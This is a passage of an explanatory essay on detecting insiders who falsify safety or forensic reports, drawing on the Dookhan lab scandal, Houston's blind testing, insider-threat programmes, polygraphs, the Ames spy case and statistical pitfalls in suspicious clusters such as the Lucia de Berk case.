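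After discovering the 90 samples, managers moved Dookhan to writing laboratory procedures, but they let her keep testing the samples she already had until 20 July. They also assigned her 26 more, and she analysed ten of them. They didn't tell the health department's leaders for more than five months. In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed over 21,000 drug convictions because of her misconduct, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General.

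Dookhan's output was twice the normal level, which did not prove that she was inventing results. Salemi's explanation was not absurd in January 2010, but he could easily have tested it by asking another chemist to retest 20 of her samples from the sealed evidence. By May 2011 there were forged initials as well, and it was no longer reasonable to attribute everything to haste.

### Rechecking a random sample

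In 2009 Salemi audited 61 of the 23,322 samples the laboratory analysed, or about 0.26%. He told the chemists which samples he had chosen before he took them out of the safe, and he had the original chemist repeat the bench tests while he watched.

The chance that random rechecks expose a fabricator at least once is easy to calculate, if a recheck always reveals a falsified item:

chance of at least one exposure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

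If the team rechecks 5% of items, each false one has a 95% chance of escaping. If the insider has falsified 20 items, the chance that all of them escape is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one exposure is about 64%. That chance reaches 95% with 59 false items.

At Salemi's retest rate of 0.26%, the chance of retesting at least one false item would be only about 5% after 20 false items, but about 93% after 1,000. Even his small sample could therefore have exposed a chemist who fabricated many results, if he had given the chemists no warning and had someone else do the tests.

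The calculation assumes that the insider can't tell which items the team will recheck. Suppose the team chooses 50 of 1,000 items to recheck and the insider can recognise 40 of them, perhaps because she has seen part of the list. She leaves those 40 alone and falsifies 20 of the other 960. The team will recheck only 10 of those 960, so each false item has about a 1% chance of being rechecked instead of 5%.

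| Share of rechecks the insider can recognise | Chance that the team rechecks each false item | Chance of at least one exposure after 20 false items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 64% |
| Half | 2.6% | 41% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 19% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

It is therefore safest to draw the sample after the results are in, when the insider can no longer change them. Someone outside her line of management should draw it. The people repeating the tests should get their specimens from a sealed store and should not know the first result. If the insider supplies the specimens for the second test, even an independent laboratory may just reproduce the misleading result.

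Rechecks use up time and material, and some tests destroy the specimen. To repeat a fire test on a wall, a laboratory would have to build a second wall or keep spare panels from the same batch. Rechecks also miss an insider who skips a test and guesses correctly. If nearly all the powders that police submit are what they appear to be, a chemist who identifies them by eye will usually be right. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a specimen that has absorbed moisture in storage.

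### Planted cases in Houston

In a known-answer test, the tester knows the true result of a case and hides it from the person tested. Laboratories have long used such tests to check their staff, but they usually announce them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes this as a weakness because analysts know they are being tested. A dishonest analyst can do the work properly during the test, much as GTPROLOGUE could answer the CIA's test questions carefully.

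The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence in criminal cases, has tried to make its tests indistinguishable from real work. It began with toxicology in September 2015 and had added firearms and controlled substances by December (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015). By November 2016 the programme also covered forensic biology and fingerprints. Before starting in each section, staff studied how real evidence arrived there. The quality division then made up cases to match and sent them through the normal workflow.

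Between 2015 and 2018 the Center planted 973 samples, and analysts completed 901 of them. They recognised 51 as tests, or about 5% of those planted. If an insider recognised only 5% of a team's checks, the chance of exposure in the worked example would fall only slightly, from 64% to 62%. An insider would probably recognise more, because someone falsifying results has a strong reason to look for planted cases, while honest analysts have little. She also wouldn't tell anybody when she found one.

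The blood-alcohol section received 317 planted samples up to July 2018. Of these, 89 were negative and 228 contained alcohol at one of five target concentrations. This mixture helps catch an analyst who skips the work. If she reported every sample as positive, she would be wrong about 28% of the planted ones and would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one of the first ten wrong. She would also have to guess the concentrations of the samples that did contain alcohol.

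The firearms results are harder to interpret because the scoring accepted "inconclusive" as an answer. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reported on 51 planted cases, in which examiners made 570 determinations between December 2015 and June 2021. None was unsatisfactory, but examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons where the bullets or cartridge cases were known to have come from the same gun or from different guns. Examiners may have been cautious, since some fired evidence carries poor marks. But an insider who wanted to protect a suspect could also answer "inconclusive" whenever it helped and never fail a test. A team using planted cases should therefore compare how often each examiner declines to give a definite answer.

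Fifty-one cases is also a small sample. If examiners made a definite error in 5.7% of cases, a run of 51 without one would still happen about one time in 20. The Houston figures also measure how reliable the analysts were, so they can't show how often the programme would catch someone deliberately falsifying results.

Even so, a planted case could have settled the question about Dookhan quickly. Hinton's managers could have had police submit a white powder that contained no drug. If Dookhan had called it cocaine by eye and then doctored the vial until the instrument gave the same result, the managers would have had far better evidence than her monthly totals. They would have had to keep her from learning what the powder was, which was unlikely while she was reviewing the laboratory's quality records.

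Houston also introduced blind verification for firearms, in which a second examiner works without knowing the first examiner's result. At Hinton, by contrast, the second chemist received the first chemist's result with the vial.

Planted cases take effort to make, need cooperation from whoever normally submits the evidence, and may annoy staff who feel their managers distrust them. The team has to remove the fictitious results before anyone acts on them. The method suits laboratories that handle thousands of similar items. It is less practical for a manufacturer that burns two test walls a year, because each wall is expensive and everybody knows which product it represents. In that case, the team would do better to inspect the rig and repeat the test.

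### When secrecy prevents contradiction

Some of these controls depend on withholding information. The insider must not know which items the team will recheck, and the second examiner must not know the first result. Organisations also restrict access to protect trade secrets or private information. But people who can't see the evidence can't contradict it. The CIA limited knowledge of the Zhomov case to five people at headquarters, which helped to protect him if he was genuine but would also make a KGB deception harder to detect.

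Hinton's limits on what it released had a similar effect. When the laboratory ran a sample through the instrument several times, it gave prosecutors only the final printout, so neither they nor the defence could see earlier runs that disagreed with it. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General was retesting 2,337 samples to check results of this kind. A defence lawyer who had seen all three printouts for a sample could have asked why the cocaine appeared only on the third run.

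An organisation can avoid much of the conflict by separating permission to read evidence from permission to change it. NIST includes read-only access among its protections for audit records. A technician's colleagues could read but not alter her instrument files, while only the person drawing the sample would know which results were due for a recheck. The second examiner could record his own answer before opening the whole file, including earlier runs and discarded readings. That would keep his judgement independent and still let him notice a contradiction.

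Wider access carries risks, because an insider can study her colleagues' files to learn what normal data look like, and each additional reader might leak a secret. If the evidence is too sensitive to share widely, the team could give complete read-only access to two or three people from different offices. The person who produced the evidence should not choose these readers, and they should not depend on her managers for promotion.

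## Monitoring staff through insider-threat programmes

Controls on the evidence make a false report harder to file, but they don't reveal whether an outsider has bribed, threatened or recruited the person who files it. To find that out, an organisation has to monitor its staff. An insider-threat programme is a standing arrangement to deter, detect and respond to harm by insiders, usually by combining computer monitoring with personnel and security records. The best-known programmes exist mainly to stop leaks and theft, so only part of their work is useful to a safety team.

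### The US government model

President Obama's Executive Order 13587 requires every executive-branch department and agency with access to classified information to run an insider-threat programme. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains how to meet the 26 minimum standards that the White House set in 2012. An agency makes a senior official responsible for the programme, assigns staff to it and trains the rest of the workforce. It arranges for security, counterintelligence, human resources, the inspector general and other offices to share what they know about employees. It also monitors what people do on its classified networks.

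A central team of analysts combines this information. Human resources may know that an engineer missed a promotion, the security office may know that he travelled abroad without reporting it, and the IT department may know that he has started working at night. Each office has little reason to act on its own information. If the analysts can't explain the combined facts, they can refer the case to investigators. An older executive order lets agencies investigate any information suggesting that keeping an employee may not be consistent with national security.

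The task force has assessed more than 97 departments and agencies. But an agency could meet all 26 standards without catching anyone, and the task force describes meeting them as only a first step.

### What CERT's cases can show

Much of the advice on what these programmes should look for comes from CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Its researchers have collected more than 3,000 insider incidents since 2001. According to *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), these are publicly disclosed cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. The main types are theft of intellectual property, fraud, IT sabotage, misuse of access, espionage, workplace violence and accidents.

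These were the commonest stresses on the culprits and the commonest behaviours that might have worried a colleague:

| Stressor | Incidents | Concerning behaviour | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | 375 | Went to work for a competitor | 89 |
| Resignation | 245 | Disgruntled | 57 |
| Change of position | 55 | Suspicious foreign travel | 55 |
| Merger or acquisition | 43 | Financial conflict of interest | 53 |
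| Emerging financial problems | 33 | Theft of physical property | 50 |

The two largest stressors both involve leaving the organisation, which fits someone who takes a customer list to a rival or wrecks a server on their last day. But an insider who is misleading a safety team has to stay, and would rather keep a good reputation there.

The counts also have no comparison group. Many honest people resign, so the 245 resignations don't show how suspicious a resignation is. If 20% of culprits had recently resigned, compared with 10% of all staff, the likelihood ratio would be about 2, which would raise the chance that an employee who had recently resigned is compromised from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500. Because the collection depends on court cases, it leaves out insiders whose employers let them go quietly, as well as anyone whose false reports passed as honest mistakes.

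### Which indicators would catch a false report

The most common methods of removing data that CERT recorded were email (141 incidents), removable media (90) and paper (80). An insider can file a false safety report without using any of them. The closest match is under sabotage, where the most common method was modifying critical data (135 incidents). A programme that logs changes to stored records could detect a technician raising a failed result after the test, but not one who entered a false figure in the first place.

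The following table is an inference from how people produce false reports. CERT's counts don't test it.

| What a programme monitors | When it could help against a false safety report |
|---|---|
| Downloads, removable media, email to personal accounts | If the insider is also stealing |
| Logins at odd hours or from new devices | If someone returns to alter a record or uses a stolen account |
| Changes to stored test records | If an instrument or colleague recorded the true result first |
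| Undeclared income, travel or outside contacts | If an outsider is paying or directing the insider |
| Resentful messages and complaints | Seldom, since a careful insider can keep quiet |

An organisation can improve its chances of detecting a compromised insider by deciding what to protect. Gardner and colleagues advise it to list its critical assets, including any whose alteration would do serious damage, and to record who can access each one and how. Most organisations will think of designs and customer data, and a safety team should ask them to add raw test records, sealed specimens and the list of planned rechecks. The programme can then concentrate on the few people who can change these assets.

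### Turning behaviour into a score

Many programmes use software to decide which employees an analyst should look into. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. The software works out what is normal for each user, such as how often they log in and how much they download. It compares new activity with this baseline and with the activity of people in similar roles, then calculates a score. If the score is high enough, it sends an analyst an alert with the user's name and the time.

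One common baseline is a moving average that gives recent days more weight. For example, the software might update it every evening like this:

new baseline = 0.1 × today's count + 0.9 × old baseline

A technician who usually opens 20 files a day and suddenly opens 200 is at ten times her baseline. But if she opens one more file each day than the day before, the baseline rises too, staying about ten files behind. After 180 working days she is opening 200 files against a baseline of about 190, which looks ordinary.

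Comparing employees with their colleagues can reveal unusual behaviour that a baseline built from their own records would miss. Annie Dookhan, the Boston drug chemist, already had a far higher output than her colleagues in 2004. Peer comparison would have picked her out, but a baseline built from her own record would have treated that output as normal. Peer comparison doesn't work for someone with a unique job, such as the only metallurgist at a small foundry.

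The framework also adjusts its sensitivity based on a user's earlier alerts, both true and false. If a false alarm makes the next one easier to trigger, an innocent employee could build up a worrying record from a single misunderstanding. Anyone who combines weak signals about a person would have to watch for this.

*Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) presents a detector that separates whether a user was active from how active they were. On simulated data, it detected short attacks mainly from activity at unusual times, while the amount of activity also helped it detect longer attacks. A false report that arrives on the usual day and in the usual format changes neither the timing nor the amount of activity.

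### Too many alerts

*Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on the use of AI agents in security, observes that insider-threat detectors still produce far more false positives than analysts can review. An employee's normal behaviour changes with each new project, so someone who understands the organisation has to keep retuning the software. An analyst needs to know the employee's role, their current task and what the data are for to tell a strange but legitimate action from a malicious one. The paper suggests that AI agents could do this work across whole organisations, which is plausible but unproven.

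Figures from real deployments are scarce. *ADR* (2026) describes a system for securing companies' use of AI agents. Human analysts judged 34% of the sessions it flagged to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were correctly detected but harmless, mostly deliberate attacks by the company's own security testers. One real problem in three alerts is a good rate. But the most common real problem was exposed passwords and keys, which happens fairly often, and a programme looking for spies or forgers would have far fewer cases to find.

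### OrgForge-IT and the limits of F1

Companies rarely release records of their own insiders, so researchers test detectors on simulated records. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) simulated 51 days at a company and asked ten AI models to find the culprits. The models searched 2,904 records, 106 of which showed misconduct. Each model first flagged employees for closer review, then examined their full histories and gave a verdict on each.

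Flynt scored the verdicts with F1, a common measure that combines precision with recall, the share of culprits a method catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Eight of the ten models caught both culprits who counted towards the score, but they also each accused one innocent employee. This gave them a recall of 100%, a precision of two-thirds and an F1 of 0.80.

DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both reached a final F1 of 0.80, but Llama flagged far more innocent employees. When Flynt ran the models on records from before the culprits did anything wrong, DeepSeek flagged one of 48 employees (2.1%) and Llama flagged 39 (81.3%). A real company using Llama this way would have to open a file on most of its staff. Llama still reached 0.80 because its second stage cleared nearly everyone its first stage had flagged, and the final F1 doesn't measure that work.

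The difference grows when culprits are rarer. In a workforce of 10,000 with ten compromised employees, if both models caught all ten and kept the same false-positive rates, DeepSeek would flag about 208 innocent people and Llama about 8,117. About one in 22 of DeepSeek's flags would be correct, compared with one in 813 of Llama's.

The innocent employee whom all eight accused was called Chris in the simulation. One of the culprits phoned him, and 17 minutes later someone logged in to his account from an unfamiliar computer. The models connected the call with the login but still treated the login as evidence against him. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared him, because they noticed that he had been working normally on his own devices the same day. As with a stolen password, an employer who misread the evidence would punish the victim.

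The results are a useful warning about F1 but a poor guide to how well any of the models would work in practice. The test had only two scored culprits in one simulated company, so falsely flagging one person, Chris, accounts for the whole gap between a score of 0.80 and a perfect one. One false flag among 48 people is consistent with a true rate from under 0.1% to about 11%. The ten models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

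Simulated culprits also behave as their designer expects. Flynt's simulated culprits copied files, worked at odd hours and wrote sour messages, but none of them filed a false report. Simulated innocents may be too simple, since real employees have sick children, second jobs and broken laptops. Flynt notes that existing detectors had an average F1 of 0.99 on CERT's simulated data but only 0.83 on a newer simulated company. If scores drop that much between two simulations, they could drop further in a real office. Beadles and Cain repeat an earlier warning that such data can confirm whether a detector finds well-defined anomalies but can't replace actual use.

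### Screening everyone with a polygraph

Some agencies also use polygraphs to test their staff's honesty. In the National Research Council's example of ten spies among 10,000 employees, a low threshold for failing the test caught most of the spies but also failed many innocent people, while a high threshold let most of the spies pass. People may also be able to alter their readings with mental exercises such as silently counting backwards, according to IT World Canada. Trained spies would benefit from this more than innocent employees who are merely nervous.

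Even if a failed polygraph test leads only to further inquiry, that inquiry takes staff time. The National Research Council pointed out that managers would have to stall the careers of many loyal employees or spend heavily to find the few real threats. It also judged the evidence for the polygraph's accuracy to be "scanty and scientifically weak".

Limiting polygraph screening to fewer employees reduces false alarms, and it can still catch as many spies if they all work in the jobs being screened. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department cut its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007. Suppose that all ten spies in the Council's example worked in the 2,500 most sensitive jobs. With the low threshold, about 398 innocent employees would fail instead of 1,598, and about one failure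 in 51 would be a spy instead of one in 201. If some of the spies worked elsewhere, the department would not test them.

### How Ames passed

Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for the KGB. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes both.

In a polygraph test in May 1986, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had asked him to work for it. He told the examiner that he had helped to recruit Soviet officials and was worried that the Soviets might approach him in his next post. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him, noting that he was "bright [and] direct". When the FBI reviewed the charts in 1993, it thought nobody had resolved his reaction, and that he had shown signs of deception when asked about disclosing secrets.

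In April 1991, Ames reacted during a polygraph test to a question about hiding contacts with foreigners. The examiner stopped after several hours and called him back four days later, when a different examiner asked the question again and he passed. CIA investigators already had doubts about his money, and a background check had just added to them. The CIA's security office received the results on the day of his first session, but nobody gave them to the examiners, who asked only routine questions about his finances.

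Some polygraph examiners later blamed their colleagues for being too friendly, since a suspect who isn't afraid of detection may not react. That explanation may be true, but defenders of the polygraph can use it to explain away any spy who passes.

The result reassured the investigators more than it should have. Suppose that the money had already raised the chance that Ames was a spy to 10%. A pass would lower it only to about 8% with the high threshold in the Council's example, and to about 2.6% with the low threshold, which is still 26 times the base rate of 1 in 1,000. Special task force members nevertheless felt that the test and the background check had given him "a clean bill of health".

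### How his money and meetings gave him away

In November 1989 a colleague who knew Ames well told the CIA that he seemed to be living beyond his means. The colleague also knew that Ames's in-laws in Colombia were not rich, although Ames told people that their wealth explained his spending. An investigator found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no sign of a mortgage, on a salary of less than $70,000. The Treasury had records of three large cash transactions.

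The inquiry then stalled. In January 1990 the investigator left for a two-month training course and nobody took over. When he returned, his superiors assigned him other leads. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, based on very limited information, that the wife's family was well known and financially stable. The investigators put the case on hold that autumn.

A joint CIA and FBI unit identified 198 employees who had known about the betrayed agents and selected 29 for closer attention. Its members admitted that the selection relied more on judgement than on a systematic method. One CIA investigator compiled a chronology of Ames's activities, and in 1992 the unit obtained his bank and credit card records, which showed that he and his wife were charging up to $30,000 a month. Since 1985, his accounts had also received about $1 million in transfers and more than $500,000 in cash from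 sources other than his salary.

The unit could then compare the dates of the deposits with those of Ames's meetings. In 1985 and 1986 he had often had lunch with Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet embassy official whom the CIA thought Ames was trying to recruit. Many of the deposits matched the dates of these lunches.

The timing of Ames's deposits was far stronger evidence than his spending. Rich in-laws, or even smuggling, could explain a large house, but not why the money arrived after lunch with a Soviet official. The FBI eventually identified more than 14 of these meetings over about 14 months. If the three days after each of 14 meetings count as a match, they cover about one day in ten. Five deposits unrelated to the meetings would all fall on those days only about once in 100,000 times. However, an analyst would have to count each payment only once, because Ames split his cash into deposits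 of under $10,000 to avoid bank reporting rules.

By October 1992 the unit was fairly certain about Ames. The FBI opened a full investigation in 1993. Its agents tapped his telephone, searched his rubbish and found notes about meetings with his handlers. They arrested him in February 1994, more than four years after his colleague's tip.

The CIA had already investigated another employee on similar grounds. In 1988 someone reported that an officer in the Soviet division was spending more than he earned. He had known about some of the betrayed agents, and he generally had trouble passing polygraph tests, so on the polygraph alone he looked guiltier than Ames. After a year the investigator established that the money came from his spouse's inheritance.

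### Warning signs that nobody put together

Ames supplied misleading evidence as well as stealing secrets. He reported some of the lunches with Chuvakhin as recruitment work, and in July 1985 he stopped filing reports, although the lunches continued. When the FBI asked about the missing reports in 1986, CIA headquarters replied that he had had three brief contacts with Chuvakhin. The FBI's Washington field office had records of many more, but nobody checked them until 1992. Someone could have found this discrepancy without monitoring software by comparing the two sets of records.

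Ames's colleagues noticed many warning signs. In Rome, one of his subordinates searched the office database and concluded that he wasn't reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official, but didn't tell any senior manager. The security officer there raised his drinking and spending with the CIA's senior officer in Rome, but the story about his wife's family seemed to settle the matter. Records of two drunken incidents at Christmas parties went into his security file, but his supervisors apparently didn't hear about them. His superior in Mexico City recommended that he get help for his drinking, but his next managers didn't know this when they put him in charge of Soviet counterintelligence. In 31 years he never received an official reprimand.

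A central team might have connected these facts, which is the best argument for having one. The team would still have needed to know which facts mattered. Ames claimed that others in his directorate had much worse drinking problems. An investigator pursuing a separate lead reviewed 90 employees of one CIA office, found ten suspects, and reported that "there are so many problem personalities...that no one stands out". If heavy drinking and sloppy paperwork are common among honest staff, they have likelihood ratios close to 1, and collecting more reports of them won't identify a spy.

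The CIA's managers also found the idea of a traitor hard to accept. In 1986 a presidential advisory board examined the earlier case of Edward Lee Howard, a former officer who had betrayed CIA operations. It blamed the Soviet division's inability "to think the unthinkable". The CIA's director demanded a change of attitude, but this seems to have had little effect on the search for the spy. For several years a single investigator handled these cases, and every new lead took him off the last one.

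### The cost to honest staff

An organisation that watches its staff closely may lose some of their goodwill, and with it their help. Gardner and colleagues report that employees who feel supported by their organisation are less likely to misbehave as insiders. This is only a correlation, and an unhappy workplace could cause both resentment and misconduct. But monitoring could cause some of the behaviour it is meant to detect if it convinces staff that their employer distrusts them.

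Privacy law also limits what a programme can collect. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer must have a specific, legitimate purpose for collecting personal data, may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose, and should collect no more than it needs. If a human resources department gathered medical or salary records to run the payroll, security analysts may not be allowed to search them. In the United States the rules vary by state and agency, and Gardner and colleagues advise programmes to involve lawyers and privacy staff from the start.

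For a safety team, the most worrying risk of monitoring is that it discourages people from speaking up. A colleague's tip first pointed to Ames, and another laboratory employee discovered Elaine Thomas's altered steel tests. Monitoring can make people who report wrongdoing look guilty. Somebody gathering proof that a manager is falsifying results may stay late, open files outside her job and copy them to a private drive, all of which would raise her risk score. If the manager receives the alerts about her, he will learn what she is doing.

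A programme can't exempt people who have made complaints, because a thief could then complain to avoid attention. But it can send alerts about them to somebody outside the chain of command they are complaining about. The National Insider Threat Task Force recommends including privacy, civil liberties and whistleblower protection officials in the group that designs a programme, and these officials would be well suited to checking how it treats complainants. For a safety team, monitoring changes to test records would also be less intrusive than reading everyone's messages, and more likely to expose a false report.

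Organisations also have to decide what a suspect may keep doing while they investigate. The Senate committee recommended promptly reviewing a suspect's access and limiting it without revealing the suspicion. The CIA confirmed the explanation of the officer with the inherited money but still removed him from sensitive operations. Yet in October 1990, while Ames's wealth was still unexplained, it moved him to its Counterintelligence Center, where he could see the files on American double-agent operations.

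## When anomalous reports cluster around one person or channel

If several odd reports lead back to one technician, the safety team should recheck the reports. It should rarely investigate the technician on that evidence alone, because in a large office some innocent person will have a similar run of anomalies by chance about every other year. The same goes for a channel, such as a laboratory, a gauge or a supplier. The team should often first find out whether the anomalies follow the technician or the gauge.

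### An office of 200 people

Suppose that 200 people each file 50 reports a year, and that 2% of reports are anomalous for innocent reasons, such as a sticky gauge or a strange specimen. An innocent person then has one anomaly a year on average. If anomalies occur independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that somebody has exactly *k* of them in a year, where *m* is the average:

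P(*k*) = e⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ / *k*!

If an innocent person averages one anomaly a year, the chance of that person having five or more in a year is 0.37%. But among 200 such people, the expected number who reach five is about 0.7 a year, and there is a 52% chance that at least one person does.

If an insider files false reports so that 10% of her reports are anomalous, she averages five anomalies a year and has a 56% chance of reaching five or more. If the manager knows that the office has one such insider, a person who reaches five is the insider about 43% of the time (0.56 out of 0.56 + 0.73). If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the office has an insider, the figure drops to about 7%.

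| Anomalies needed for a flag | Innocent people flagged per year | Chance of flagging the insider | Precision if one insider is present | Precision if the chance of one is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 88% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 73% | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 56% | 43% | 7% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 38% | 76% | 24% |
| 7 | 0.02 | 24% | 93% | 59% |

Reaching five anomalies has a likelihood ratio of about 153, so it is much stronger evidence than a failed polygraph. Most people who reach five would still be innocent, because a one-in-ten chance that a group of 200 contains one insider gives each person only a 1-in-2,000 chance of being that insider.

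The 7% is also an average over everyone with five or more anomalies. The chance of being the insider is about 3% for someone with exactly five and about 78% for someone with eight, so a manager who knows the exact count should use it.

### What can go wrong with the count

These figures depend on assumptions that often fail in offices. A technician who files 100 reports a year instead of 50 will average two anomalies, and her chance of reaching five rises from 0.37% to about 5%. The manager therefore has to divide each person's anomalies by the number of reports they filed, or by another measure of how many chances they had to have one.

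It isn't always obvious what to divide the number of reports by. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for Britain's Royal Statistical Society on nurses and doctors suspected of murdering patients, describes a hospital where most deaths occurred in the morning, when most nurses were at work. Most full-time nurses there saw more deaths on duty than occurred while they were off duty, though they had done nothing wrong.

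Harder work can have a larger effect. If an innocent person's cases are so difficult that 6% of her reports are anomalous, she has an 18% chance of reaching five anomalous reports in a year. If the office has ten such people, the expected number of innocent people who reach five rises from 0.7 to about 2.5 a year, and with one insider present, precision falls from 43% to 18%. An insider with a 10% rate is only about three times as likely to reach five as an innocent colleague working on the same hard cases.

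Even people with identical jobs differ in ways nobody has measured. If half the staff have a 1% rate and half a 3% rate, the average is still 2%, but about 1.9 innocent people a year will reach five. Statisticians call this extra-Poisson variation, and Green and colleagues suggest allowing for it when some causes are unknown. A team can estimate it by comparing the spread of past years' counts with the spread the formula predicts.

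Anomalies also tend to occur together. If they always come in pairs, as when a faulty gauge spoils two reports at once, and each person still averages one anomaly a year, the expected number of innocent people who reach five rises from 0.7 to about 2.9. Where possible, an analyst should count separate causes, so that five bad readings from one gauge in one morning count once.

The manager also needs to know how many people and how many kinds of anomaly someone searched to find the cluster. In an example from Green and colleagues, 1,000 events fall at random over a year. Any particular day has less than a 1% chance of receiving eight or more, but the chance that at least one day does is above 93%. If a colleague named the technician before anyone had counted, the chance of her having a cluster this large by coincidence is 0.37%. If the manager found her by ranking all 200 people, the relevant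 figure is 52%, the chance that at least one of them would have such a cluster by coincidence. If he ranked them on ten unrelated kinds of anomaly, he should expect about seven flags from coincidence alone.

The hardest mistake to spot afterwards is deciding what counts as an anomaly once there is a suspect. Suppose 2% of everyone's reports are clearly anomalous and another 4% are borderline. If a reviewer counts the borderline reports only for the suspect, the suspect's expected count rises from one to three, and her chance of reaching five rises from 0.37% to 18%. An honest reviewer may do this simply by looking harder at her reports than at anyone else's.

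Green and colleagues describe an experiment that provides some evidence of this problem. Forensic pathologists assessed a child's death from the same medical findings but with different background details. They were more likely to call it homicide if they read that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Experts disagree about whether such details are a legitimate part of the judgement. But if a reviewer relies on a suspicion to classify evidence, that evidence can no longer be used to test the suspicion.

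### Lucia de Berk

Lucia de Berk, a Dutch children's nurse, went to prison after investigators made most of these mistakes. Colleagues had gossiped for months about her difficult childhood and striking personality when a child in her care died suddenly, and the hospital immediately treated the death as suspicious. Officials then identified eight more suspicious deaths or resuscitations from her shifts, and investigators found others at two hospitals where she had worked before. A court convicted her in 2003 of four murders and three attempted murders. After an appeal in 2004, she stood convicted of seven murders and three attempts.

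At the first trial of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk, a criminologist testified that the probability of so many deaths on her shifts was 1 in 342 million. To get this figure, the criminologist calculated a p-value for each of the three hospitals (the chance of a result at least that extreme if de Berk made no difference) and multiplied the three together. *Statistics and Serial Killer Nurses* (2021) begins its account of the case with three small tables of data.

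Multiplying p-values makes ordinary results look very unlikely. Suppose a nurse works at three hospitals and has an average record at each, with a p-value of 50%. The product is 12.5%, and if she had worked at 20 hospitals it would be about one in a million. The standard method for combining p-values, due to R.A. Fisher, gives 66% for the three average hospitals, and about 1 in 1.6 million for three p-values whose product is 1 in 342 million.

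The multiplication exaggerated the case by a factor of about 200, but most of the error had other causes. According to Green and colleagues, statisticians also criticised how the data were collected and said the model was too simple for a real ward. They thought the true probability might have been as high as 1 in 25. At that probability, about eight out of 200 innocent nurses would have a record at least as bad, so such a record would be unremarkable.

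There were also innocent reasons for de Berk to have more deaths on her shifts. She was a highly rated nurse who had quickly qualified for harder tasks. Around the same time, managers began moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward. A conscientious nurse also checks her patients more often, so she is more likely to discover a death before her shift ends. A safety team can just as easily wrongly suspect a careful technician who records every odd reading while her colleagues ignore theirs.

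Once investigators suspected de Berk, other weak evidence began to look incriminating. It included toxicology results that seemed to support poisoning in two patients, and diary entries about "a very great secret" and a "compulsion". Richard Gill, a statistician who later helped to write the Royal Statistical Society's report, campaigned against the conviction. In Leiden University's *‘In a normal murder case, you actually have a body’* (2023), he says that investigators who have only a suspicious cluster may assume there is a murderer and concentrate on evidence that fits. A court acquitted de Berk at a retrial in 2010.

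### When a cluster leads to other evidence

Clusters can still be useful evidence. Other doctors noticed that unusually many patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, were dying. Police investigated in 1998 and found too little evidence to charge him. They later learned that somebody had altered patients' wills in his favour. Further inquiries showed that he had given lethal doses of sedatives to healthy patients and falsified their records to make them look ill. In 2000 a jury convicted him of 15 murders, and investigators suspected as many as 250. Green and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that routine monitoring of death rates would have raised the alarm years earlier.

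The case against Jane Bolding, an American intensive-care nurse, began with an even more striking cluster. She had been the primary nurse for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist testified that the odds against this being chance were about 100 trillion to one. But nobody had seen her inject a patient, and the post-mortem results could not show whether anyone had been poisoned. A judge excluded her confession, which followed a 23-hour interrogation, because the police had coerced it. The trial judge acquitted her in 1988, saying that the state had at most placed her at the scene.

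If Bolding's figures were roughly right, chance was a very poor explanation. But ruling out chance doesn't establish guilt, because a cluster can have other innocent causes. In Toronto, suspicion fell on a nurse after a cluster of deaths among newborn babies, but people later learned that new latex products in feeding tubes and bottles could have been responsible. On an English ward, a statistician identified the date when deaths had begun to rise, and a neonatologist recognised it as the day the hospital changed its supplier of milk formula. In both cases the cluster was real, but the hospital needed to examine a supply channel rather than a person.

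Shipman's altered records were stronger evidence against him than his death rate, because a doctor with very ill patients can have a high death rate innocently but has little innocent reason to rewrite their histories. A safety team that finds a cluster should look for similar evidence, such as a test result that somebody changed afterwards. If the team searches competently and finds none, an innocent cause becomes more likely.

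### The Royal Statistical Society's guidance

The Royal Statistical Society published the report by Green and colleagues in September 2022. In its summary, *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical “murder” cases*, the Society asks investigators to consider separately whether the deaths could have happened for reasons other than murder and, if they were murders, whether the suspect was responsible. An investigator who starts with the suspect will tend to skip the first question.

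The guidance recommends several precautions that a safety team could adopt with little change:

- People who classify the events should not know which of them involve the suspect.
- Analysts should compare like with like and account for other plausible causes, such as a change in patients or staffing.
- A panel of experts independent of both the suspect and the employer should supervise the investigation.

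The third precaution matters because managers have interests of their own. Managers who cut staff before deaths rose may prefer an explanation that blames one nurse. A laboratory director who bought a cheap gauge has the same reason to blame the technician who uses it.

Green and colleagues also warn against treating a low p-value as the chance that the suspect is innocent. They put the prior odds that any given medical professional is a serial killer at around one in millions. At those odds, coincidence might still be the more likely explanation for a cluster that is a million times more probable under murder than under coincidence. False reporting is surely more common than serial murder, so a safety team can assume less extreme prior odds, but it still has to take them into account.

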